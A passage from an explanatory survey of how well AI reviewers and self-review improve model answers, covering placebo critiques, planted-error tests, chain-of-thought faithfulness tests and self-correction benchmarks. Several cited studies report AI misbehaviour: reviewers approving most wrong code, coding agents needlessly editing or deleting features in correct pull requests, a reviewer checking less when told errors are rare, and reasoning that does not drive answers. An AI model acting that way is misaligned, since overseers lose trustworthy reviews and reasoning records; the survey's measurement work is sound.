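The comparison can't show that uptake caused the difference in accuracy, because the protocols also differ in their prompts, memory, number of rounds and approval rules. In broadcast, a reviewer who proposes a correction can replace the shared answer directly, so part of broadcast's 93.5% uptake follows from its rules. In the pipeline, the critique arrives in a separate field marked as advice, which the solver can ignore. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing whole designs.

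Token use also differs, ranging from 48,000 per problem for the single agent to 616,000 for broadcast. The pipeline's 400,000 tokens would be enough for about 22 one-shot answers, but the paper doesn't include a majority vote over that many answers as a baseline. It is therefore unclear how much of either protocol's gain comes from review rather than extra computation.

The answer key may also have inflated the pipeline reviewer's precision. The reviewer's instructions forbid it to approve an answer when the advice it receives contains a failure verdict. On a retry, some of its objections may therefore come from the evaluator's verdict on the previous answer rather than from problems the reviewer found in the new one.

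One published run shows how hard it can be to assign blame for a wrong answer. The problem is to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded, which is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰. The solver answered 1. The reviewer objected twice, the second time proposing √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. The square of the right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹ + 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰, so the reviewer's value is very slightly too small and would also have failed, although Yang and colleagues present the run as a case of a correct signal that the system failed to use. The second objection also came after the solver's last turn, so the solver could not respond to it, yet the run would still be logged as "neglect".

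### Changing how the critique reaches the solver

Yang and colleagues also changed the pipeline itself while keeping the model, the reviewer's prompt and the number of rounds the same, which makes the comparison tighter. In one version, the solver had to begin its reply with a sentence of the form "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ...". Final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake fell from 33.6% to 20.0% (or 17.5%, since the paper gives both), probably because the solver could satisfy the instruction by writing the sentence without changing its answer.

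Another version placed the critique in the solver's main working context, next to the current draft. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, and accuracy at the first submission rose from 72.8% to 74.5%. Compared with the original pipeline, however, uptake fell from 33.6% to about 25%, and repair after a correct critique fell from 5.1% to 4.4%. The change improved follow-through only in comparison with the forced acknowledgment, although the abstract describes it as a partial improvement.

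Accuracy rose while uptake fell. The researchers suggest that the new layout helped the solver settle easier problems earlier, so the problems that still drew a correct critique were harder. That is plausible, but it means uptake can be misleading even when comparing two versions of the same system. The final gain of 1.1 points is also small for a single run of each version. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points, although a paired analysis of the same problems would be more precise.

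Giving the original pipeline more rounds of review also raised final accuracy to 86.3%, but used 557,000 tokens per problem. The extra rounds made the solver more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one after a false rejection, which happened in 18.3% of such cases, up from 8.3%.

A smaller replication with a different model, Gemma 3 27B, reversed the ranking of the two protocols. On 835 problems, the pipeline's critiques were again more precise than broadcast's (88.1% against 72.2%), and its solver again ignored most of the correct ones (uptake was 9.2%, against 74.2% in broadcast). Yet the pipeline finished with 65.6% of its answers right, compared with 58.7% for broadcast. At the first submission, broadcast scored 38.3%, below the 42.6% of a single one-shot answer. The models in broadcast may have been talking each other out of right answers, in which case high uptake would be no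 advantage.

The results for both models show that a precise reviewer can have very little influence. Similarly, solvers in *Feedback Friction* (2025) fell short of their target accuracy even with feedback from a model that had seen the answers. But Yang and colleagues' evidence doesn't support raising uptake for its own sake. A developer who changes the interface should check *r*, *d* and final accuracy together.

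### When most changed answers are wrong

Even when the answer does change, the new one is often wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied 14 combinations of five models, four sets of mathematics and science questions, and two methods. The methods were a debate between three copies of a model and a model's review of its own answer. In every combination, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

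The paper counts an error as "detected" whenever the answer changes, although its title suggests that models notice errors and then fail to fix them. The model may have spotted a mistake, solved the problem again and made an error, or just written the same value differently. A single annotator checked 30 selected cases and initially agreed with the automatic label on 22, though most of the disagreements concerned answers that the program couldn't parse. The study therefore measures the last step of the chain and doesn't show whether a correct warning came before it.

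Adding more agents, rounds or reviews can improve accuracy even if most changes end in a wrong answer, although Nilayam and colleagues argue otherwise. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged, but the share of changed answers that are wrong counts these miscorrections together with damage, where a right answer becomes wrong.

The share of changed answers that are wrong doesn't show whether the changes helped overall. Suppose a model changes 100 answers, and 84 of the new ones are wrong. If all 100 drafts were wrong, the model has gained 16 right answers and lost none. If 30 of the drafts were right and the model made all of them wrong, it has gained 16 right answers and lost 30.

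The paper's own debate results show how poorly that share predicts the effect on accuracy:

| Model and benchmark | Changed answers that were wrong | First-round accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 42.0% | −9.0 |
| gpt-4.1, AIME | 84.2% | 36.7% | +8.5 |
| gpt-4.1-nano, MATH-500 | 80.3% | 67.4% | −1.2 |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-500 | 78.7% | 75.9% | −1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 73.1% | 80.2% | +0.4 |
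| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 66.9% | 66.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 64.4% | 79.4% | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 53.5% | 68.6% | +5.4 |

The largest gain, 8.5 points, came from gpt-4.1 on AIME, a set of 60 contest problems, even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong. Most of its initial answers were wrong, so it had many errors to fix and few correct answers to lose. Better reasoning may not explain the whole gain, because about 6.7 points came in the first round of debate, which the researchers think may be an effect of majority voting among the three copies.

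Predicting the effect on accuracy requires knowing how many of the changed answers had been right. The researchers report under 2%, which is hard to reconcile with their results. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers, it changed 126 of about 580, and 43 of the new answers were right. If under 2% of the changes had replaced right answers, accuracy should have risen by several points. It fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers. Unless a rise in unreadable answers caused the fall, about 55 of the 126 changes must have replaced right answers. Logging changes to right drafts separately would let a developer measure how common they are instead of assuming that they are rare.

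### Testing for rubber-stamping

If a test set yields too few wrong drafts for these measures, a developer can make more by planting errors. They take drafts known to be right, add one error to a copy of each, and send the originals and the copies to the reviewer in separate calls, without saying which is which. Then they compare how often the reviewer approves the originals with how often it approves the copies.

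*Youden's J* is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer rejects minus the share of right drafts it rejects. It is about 0 for a rubber-stamping reviewer and 1 for a perfect one. In the invented log, it is 0.75 − 0.125, or 0.625. The test needs a reasonable number of drafts. If a reviewer approves 90 of 100 originals and 80 of 100 altered copies, the difference in approval rates is 10 points with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is barely enough to distinguish the reviewer from a rubber-stamping one.

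*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran this comparison with real errors. Ten current models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, in which every wrong implementation was paired with a right one that the same model wrote for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. Three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the right ones. No reviewer had a J above 0.15, and each told apart only 4% to 19% of the pairs. The strict reviewers were hardly better at finding the broken code, though they would look diligent to anyone who counted only their objections. The result applies only to reviewers given the same information, so a reviewer that can run tests might do better.

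Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to model reviewers, separates these two qualities. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well the reviewer tells wrong work from right, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it rejects. To calculate d′, a developer converts the rejection rates for wrong and right drafts into standard normal units and subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer that rejects 20% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones has a d′ of about 0.4, and so does one that rejects 60% and 43%. Telling a reviewer to be stricter may move it from the first pair of rates to the second without improving its sensitivity.

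A test needs correct drafts as much as it needs drafts with planted errors. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had three coding agents review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. If the test had included only faulty code, this habit of editing would have raised the agents' scores. When an external checker reviewed the same changes and reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs.

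### Choosing errors to plant

Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) planted 480 errors of eight kinds to test the checks on a system that turns questions into database queries. Checks written as fixed rules stopped every error of the kind they were built for, and checks that relied on a model's judgement stopped 70% to 90%. But the same system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model actually produced. It also stopped more than a third of the unaltered right answers, so the planted-error results overstate how well it detected even planted errors.

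One reason for the gap is that a crude planted error contradicts the text around it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) altered scientific manuscripts, for example changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results section. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages. Real errors often run consistently through the draft. *VADE* (2026), a system for producing professional analysis tasks, normally has a second worker derive each answer without seeing the first worker's answer. When its developers replaced the second worker with an inspector who read the existing analysis alongside the evidence, the inspector missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A planted error should therefore carry through to everything that depends on it. The text-to-SQL researchers did this by running each altered query and having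 the model rewrite its answer from the new results.

How well a model corrects an error also depends on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors either in a user's message or as part of their own earlier output, and found that they were much worse at correcting the errors in their own output. If a system has a model review its own drafts, any drafts altered for a test have to appear exactly where real ones do.

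The test can also change how carefully the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs and could look up each of nine figures in the company's accounts. When its instructions gave an error rate of 3%, although the true rate was 30%, it made about 7 fewer lookups per brief. A reviewer that expects half the drafts to be wrong may check more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so the developer should not announce the test or its error rate. Scattering the altered drafts thinly among normal work also helps. The experiment used one model on one kind of task, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

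Errors that people have already found are a useful supplement. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected 1,800 code changes that had introduced a bug which a person later confirmed and fixed. The best review agent identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged, but 64.2% of those found afterwards. The second figure is probably closer to measuring what a team wants from an extra reviewer, since those bugs had already passed the existing checks. Both figures measure recall, so they need a false-rejection rate beside them, and they leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

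Running the altered drafts through the whole stage also tests for neglect, but an error can disappear from the final output even if no model detected it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted errors in the material that a model acting as counsel gave to a model acting as judge. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings adopted the error, but the judges openly corrected it in just 9% of cases, rising to 25% when the prompt stated their duty to do so. When a judge neither adopted nor corrected the error, it may have checked the record without mentioning the problem, or it may have recalled the case from training. If it relied on recall, the low adoption rate would not carry over to a case the model had never seen.

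## Testing whether the content of the advice matters

Even when a correct critique comes before a repair, the decider might have found the error anyway. It also had a second attempt and a prompt to look for improvements, and a log of drafts, critiques and final answers isn't enough to separate these influences.

A *placebo critique* has the form of a critique but contains no information about the draft. It works like the placebo in a drug trial, a pill that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. Researchers give one group the placebo because some patients recover without the drug. If answers improve as much after a placebo critique as after a real one, there is no evidence that the reviewer's comments helped.

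### A ladder of controls

A full test runs the same tasks under five conditions. The accuracies here are invented.

| Condition | What the decider receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing more; the draft is the final answer | 60% |
| Revision without critique | The draft and a request to improve it | 63% |
| Generic critique | The draft and a fixed remark, such as "check each calculation" | 63% |
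| Shuffled critique | The draft and a critique that the reviewer wrote for another task | 64% |
| Real critique | The draft and the reviewer's critique of it | 70% |

A test that compared only the first and last rows would credit the review with all 10 points. The other rows split the gain:

- The *second-pass effect* is 63 − 60 = 3 points. The decider gains this much from trying again.
- The *form effect* is 64 − 63 = 1 point. This comes from having something that looks like a critique in the prompt.
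- The *content effect* is 70 − 64 = 6 points. Only this part depends on the critique matching the draft.

If the real critique had scored 64%, the developer could have dropped the reviewer, kept the second pass and lost about a point. The split requires the same drafts, decider, revision prompt and settings in every condition. The developer still needs the matched-compute baseline, since even the second pass uses tokens.

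Separating the content effect from the form effect also requires more tasks than measuring the total gain. On 200 tasks, a content effect of 6 points is a net difference of 12 tasks. If the real and shuffled critiques lead to different outcomes on 30 tasks, the real critiques do better on 21 and the shuffled ones on 9, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the outcomes differ on 50 tasks, the counts are 31 and 19, and the p-value is about 0.12. A form effect of 1 point is a net difference of two tasks, which no test could distinguish from zero.

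The choice of placebo also affects the result. If the decider's draft for the jacket problem is $44 and the shuffled critique is about the speed of a train, the decider can easily identify the critique as irrelevant and ignore it. A critique from another discount problem looks more convincing, but it might help by accident ("apply the discounts one at a time") or do harm by making the decider look for an error that isn't there. If the shuffled critique had scored 61%, the content effect would have been 9 points and the form effect −2, even though the real critique was no better. Also reporting the gap between the real and generic critiques guards against this.

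A critique usually contains both a verdict and an explanation, and shuffling removes the information in both. To test whether the explanation is worth including, a developer can add a condition in which the decider is told only that its draft is wrong.

The reverse experiment keeps the content and changes the form. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does this for machine translation by rewriting each piece of feedback in a different tone or layout while keeping the score, main issue and main recommendation. It also varies the amount of supporting detail, and acknowledges that this changes the content somewhat.

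### Early comparisons of revision with and without critique

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) compared two of these conditions. Models of several sizes revised harmful replies, either after writing a critique or directly. A preference model, which predicts the reply people would choose, then scored how harmless the revisions were. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers also read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies.

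This suggests that most of the improvement in the large models came from the second pass. But the revision prompt already included an instruction to remove harmful content, so a critique may have had little to add. The result may not hold for tasks where the error is hard to find.

Researchers have run the same comparison on people. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which some students revised an essay using feedback from GPT-3.5 and others received only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect, but ratings of its usefulness differed between the two groups by 1.19 standard deviations. Asking users whether the advice helped can therefore suggest a much larger benefit than scoring their work does.

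### A full ladder for writing tasks

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested all five conditions on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model scores. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote and revised the drafts. The main critic was another copy of that model, trained with a reward for critiques that identify a real weakness, that the writer follows, and that improve the part of the text they address. In the shuffled condition, each draft received this critic's comments on a different draft. The last row shows a much larger critic without this training.

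| Condition | Score | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 72.33 | |
| Revision without critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Shuffled critique, trained critic | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Real critique, trained critic | 75.11 | +2.78 |
| Real critique, untrained gpt-oss-120b | 73.82 | +1.49 |

For the trained critic, the second-pass effect is 0.97 points, the form effect is −0.42 and the content effect is 2.23. The negative form effect suggests the mismatched critiques did some harm, so the 1.77-point gap between the real and generic critiques is a more cautious estimate of the content effect. By either measure, most of the gain came from comments that matched the draft.

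The untrained critic helped much less. The writer's score rose by 1.49 points with its critique and by 0.97 without any critique, so its comments added only about half a point. Most developers also use an untrained critic, because they prompt an existing model to review drafts rather than train one. If they compared only the draft with the revision, they would credit the critic with nearly three times its actual contribution.

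The paper gives no error bars for these scores, but it does report that repeated sets of outputs from one model typically vary by about 0.1 points on WritingBench. The 1.77-point gap is therefore unlikely to be random variation in the model's output, although this doesn't account for the choice of writing tasks. A model assigned the scores, so they also depend on the kind of writing that model rates highly. Three people compared texts for 50 of the tasks, but those texts came from models that had gone through further training, not from the five conditions.

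A small content effect can mean that the critique is poor or that the decider cannot carry it out. Kim and colleagues separated these causes by changing one model at a time. Using a larger model to revise the same draft with the same critique increased the improvement by 0.31 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, while using a larger model to write the critique, with the same reviser, increased it by only 0.02 to 0.15 points. In one case, a larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of a martial-arts story, including its symbolism, its climax and a rival's role. The 8-billion-parameter writer added a few of the suggested symbols but made none of the other changes. It followed a smaller critic's simpler requests much more closely.

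### A placebo that did as well as real errors

In programming, the advice can include facts that the model lacked when it wrote its draft, such as which test failed. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested whether such facts help small code models. The study was preregistered, meaning that the comparisons and the thresholds for success were fixed before the results came in.

The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40 programming tasks that were difficult for it. In each condition, the model wrote four programs per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one program passed the task's public tests. A controller wrote repair prompts based on earlier errors and updated itself during the run. İşcan compared it with two placebos and a version of the same controller that did not update.

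| Condition | Tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Placebo with the same layout but no error content | 12 |
| Real error content | 10 |
| Error content from a different task | 8 |
| Controller without updates | 7 |

To pass, the real error content had to lead to at least five more solved tasks than each placebo and at least three more than the controller without updates. It met only the threshold for the controller without updates. İşcan also trained the model on the error content. The model solved 8 tasks after training on real pairs of tasks and errors, the same number as without this training, and 10 after training on mismatched pairs.

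The experiment found no sign that real error content beats a well-made placebo, but it is too small to show that the two are equally good. Each comparison depends on the six to eight tasks where one condition succeeded and the other failed, and a real advantage of 5 percentage points would be only two tasks out of 40. İşcan does not claim equivalence, which would require a test that can rule out any difference above a stated margin. The study also covers only models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may be too weak to use an error report. The planned check against hidden tests did not go ahead because the error content failed the first screen.

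A placebo should remove only the information whose effect the developer wants to measure. In the pilot, the first version of the content-free prompt left out the programming task as well as the error information, and gave a made-up function name, so any real critique would have beaten it. İşcan noticed the problem and restored the task before the main run.

### The same controls in training

Developers also use critiques to train models, and the same controls can show what a model learns from them. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a large "teacher" model criticise a smaller "student" model's answers and write corrected ones. The student then learned to produce the corrected answer from the problem, its own attempt and the critique, although after training it receives only the problem.

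In one experiment, the researchers trained the student on three versions of a set of about 10,000 problems. The student's attempts and the corrected answers were identical in all three, and only the critiques differed. The table gives percent accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
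| Fixed generic text | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Written for other problems | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Relevant critiques did best on all three benchmarks, and mismatched ones did worse than generic text, as in the writing experiment. However, AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME24 has 30, so relevant critiques beat generic text by only about two problems on the first and one or two on the second. The spread between training runs doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having so few problems.

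The paper also reports that leaving out the critiques caused up to "114% degradation" on AMC23. No score can fall by more than 100%, so the researchers presumably divided the difference by the lower score. These experiments concern what a model learns from critiques, so they don't show how a decider responds to a critique when the pipeline runs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested how much an explanation adds to a bare verdict. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning but still failed 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. They then asked it to revise those answers after one of three critiques. The model fixed at least one answer on 7.1% of these questions when told only that the solution was incorrect, on 6.9% when also given the correct final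 answer, and on 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique.

Not all of the gap between 7% and 55% measures skill at finding faults. A step-by-step critique can contain much of the correct solution, and a reviser that copies it will succeed. The figure for the supplied answer is also odd, because a model that copied the answer would have scored close to 100%. Either the model rarely copied it or the count excludes copied answers. The model had already failed all the questions, so revision couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The comparison also has no condition in which the model simply tried again, so luck may account for some of the 7%.

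The gap was much smaller after training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on both first attempts and revisions, then tested them without critiques on eight benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.6% accuracy when the revisions had followed a bare verdict and 47.1% when they had followed a step-by-step critique. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% and 68.3%. The best comparison methods without revisions reached 42.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 64.5% for Qwen3-8B, so training with bare verdicts produced about 40% of the gain seen with step-by-step critiques. The method also gives extra weight to successful but unusual revisions, which probably contributed to the gain in both versions.

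### Analysis written before any answer

The same question arises when a model writes an analysis, often called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the analysis by changing the analysis and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes this about the jacket: "The first discount brings the price to $60. The second takes off 20% of $60, which is $12. The customer pays $48."

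| Test | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the analysis and asks for the answer | The model sees only the problem |
| Truncate | Cuts the analysis short and asks for the answer | The text ends after "$60" |
| Corrupt | Changes one step and has the model continue | "$60" becomes "$65" |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the analysis with the same meaning | "The jacket now costs sixty dollars" |
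| Resample | Has the model rewrite the analysis many times from a chosen step | Ten new endings after "$60" |

If the answer is still $48 after deletion or truncation, the missing text was not necessary for this problem. Corrupting a step is more informative if the change should produce a particular new answer. A model that follows the altered step here should answer $52, which would be much stronger evidence of influence than an arbitrary wrong answer. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so a change suggests that the model depends on the wording and not just the meaning. Resampling without altering the text shows how much the answer varies anyway, and therefore how many of the changes in the other tests could be due to chance.

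All five tests also work on a critique from another model. If the reviewer writes that the second discount should be calculated on $60, the developer can change the $60 to $80. A decider that follows the altered advice will subtract $16 and answer $44.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it, or replaced it with filler text. Answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks they depended on it less in larger models.

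Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar spread within a single model. They collected problems that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. Corrupting a step probably matters less on easy problems because the model can work out the answer without its written steps.

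Jia and Mu's results suggest that the kind of corruption can matter a great deal, although they attribute less than 1% of the explained variation to it and almost all to the difficulty of the task. On the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations, while misleading sentences did so in at most 24.2%. A developer should therefore corrupt the type of content that the analysis is supposed to contribute, such as a number in a calculation.

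### Problems with the tests

A stated answer at the end of the analysis can distort the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that they tend to repeat an explicit line such as "The answer is 48" instead of working the answer out from the steps. Corrupting an early step but leaving that line in place can therefore make the reasoning look unimportant, while a corruption that also changes the line can make the reasoning look decisive even though the model may have used only that line. Researchers should therefore remove the stated answer from the analysis before the test.

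Corrupted text can also be so strange that it causes problems of its own. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) deals with this by replacing one step with text of the same length from another problem, the equivalent of a shuffled critique. Across 1,733 cases, swapping a randomly chosen step lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Swapping a step that had appeared unnecessary in another test lowered it by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The same swap lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another, so a small average effect can hide a type of task where the step matters.

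Many of these experiments also use only problems that the model got right. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this as standard practice. This restriction makes a changed answer easy to interpret, but the test can show only whether bad reasoning spoils a right answer. Testing whether good reasoning corrects a wrong answer requires problems that the model gets wrong when it answers without analysis.

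### Models trained to reason at length

Newer reasoning models might recover from errors more easily because their long analyses often return to earlier steps. Jia and Mu found that errors carried through less often in one such model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, than in the other two models they tested.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a reasoning model's analysis after which the text already written is enough to reproduce the final answer. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the text before this point, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the text after it. The later text often included passages that questioned or rechecked the answer, but these had little or no influence on it.

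This result shows that a passage of apparent doubt is poor evidence that the model was still deciding. It doesn't show that rechecking never works. If a recheck had changed the model's answer, the text before it would not have been enough to reproduce the final answer, and the boundary would have come later. The text after the boundary therefore contains mostly checks that found nothing to change. The result also suggests that a developer could often stop the analysis earlier and save tokens, but the boundary is harder to find without knowing the final answer.

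### What an unchanged answer can mean

An answer may stay the same during a test because the model could reach it in two independent ways. If the model can calculate $48 both in writing and internally, it will still answer $48 when only one of those calculations is removed. Removing the written calculation therefore shows that the text was unnecessary on this problem, but not that the model ignored it.

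The model may also have read the altered step and rejected it. Jia and Mu tried to separate continuations that silently ignored the corrupted step from those that noticed and corrected it. A judging model classed between 4% and 89% of the continuations as silently ignoring the step, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other on these labels, but disagreed with the study's automatic labels in about a quarter of cases. Researchers can reliably measure whether the answer was wrong, but establishing why it stayed right is much harder.

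A check can also be worth keeping even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a developer deletes the analysis on 100 tasks and the answer stays the same on 90 of them. On the other 10, deletion turns eight right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones. The analysis therefore added 6 percentage points to accuracy.

The analysis can also be useful as a record. An engineer investigating a failed payment can check a written calculation line by line, even if the model would have produced the same answer without it.

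### Critique before a score

Many systems use a model to judge other models' work, and developers often ask it to write a critique before it gives a score. As with any analysis before an answer, listing the faults first might make the score more accurate, but an imaginary fault might also lower it.

The simplest test moves the explanation after the verdict. A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation placed there can't influence the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses two prompts, one that asks for a verdict alone and one that asks for a verdict followed by a short explanation. If the verdicts differ, the request for an explanation must have caused the difference, not the explanation itself.

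Writing the explanation before the score doesn't always help. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge to score short texts from 0 to 2. The researchers adapted an earlier method that asked for the explanation first, but found that scores agreed better with human ratings when the score came first. They needed only the scores, so they then left out the explanation, which cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10. This finding concerns one judge on a simple scale, and a critique may be more useful when the judge has to check a long proof or weigh several requirements.

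Kim and colleagues' judge uses a more elaborate version of the same design. Before giving a critique its final score, it rates whether the critique was valid, whether the writer followed it, whether the text improved, and whether the changes stayed true to the original task. When the researchers gave the same instructions to Claude Opus 4.8, the two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs both had ranked. This suggests that the scores don't depend heavily on the choice of judge. It doesn't show that the four preliminary ratings improved the scores, because both judges wrote those ratings first. Testing that would require comparing human ratings with scores from both the original judge and a version that gives only the final score.

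## Models reviewing their own answers

In self-review, a single model writes a draft, criticises it and decides whether to change it, without outside information such as test results. Researchers also call this *intrinsic self-correction*.

Self-review could work because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 3,551 takes some effort, but one multiplication confirms that 53 and 67 are right.

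Self-review could fail because the model may miss an error for the same reason it made it, as with the $44 answer to the jacket problem. Checking the jacket's price is also no easier than calculating it, so the review amounts to doing the same calculation again.

### Self-Refine and the first objections

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks in 2023. These are the scores for GPT-4, the strongest of their three main models:

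| Task | Draft | After self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronym generation | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code optimisation | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The scores use different scales. The dialogue scores appear to be shares of head-to-head comparisons, since each model's draft and revision scores add up to 100. If the review had made no difference, drafts and revisions would each have won about half. GPT-4's revisions won three-quarters, a large gain but smaller than a jump from 25 to 75 suggests.

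Code optimisation can be measured automatically, and the paper includes some of the controls from the previous section. ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs in its drafts, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% after a generic remark about efficiency, and 27.5% after its own specific feedback. So less than half of the 3.6-point gain came from making the feedback specific to the program.

Mathematics scores barely changed for any of the three models. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good, but a quarter of all its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, scores rose by at least 5 points.

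Huang and colleagues replied later that year with tests on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA). Without the answer key, every model lost accuracy:

| Model | Test | Draft | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
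| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

All models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so a difference of two or three points is four to six questions and could be chance. Losses of 20 points or more are too large to be chance. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often sound plausible, and Huang and colleagues think the request to look for problems pushed the models towards them. The wording of the request also mattered, as Llama-2 fell to 43.5% on GSM8K when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

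Huang and colleagues also reran one of Self-Refine's successes, constrained generation, in which a model has to write text that includes a long list of given words. The original paper had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 with ChatGPT, while the rerun produced a smaller one, from 53.0 to 61.1. The original prompts had stated the full requirement clearly only at the feedback stage. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the draft alone scored 81.8, and self-review, which took seven calls instead of one, lowered the score to 75.1. Some of Self-Refine's gain had therefore come from information that the first prompt could have included.

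A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues, as summarized in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. One early explanation for such failures was that models cannot find their mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), GPT-4 was the best of five models at locating mistakes in written reasoning, but was only 53% accurate. Later experiments have complicated that explanation and have also covered models trained to check their own reasoning.

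### Errors in the model's own reply

In *Self-Correction Bench*, the *blind spot* compares how often a model still reaches the right answer when an error is in its own unfinished reply and when the same error is in a user's message:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own reply) / (success with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial sums answered wrongly to faulty steps in longer solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

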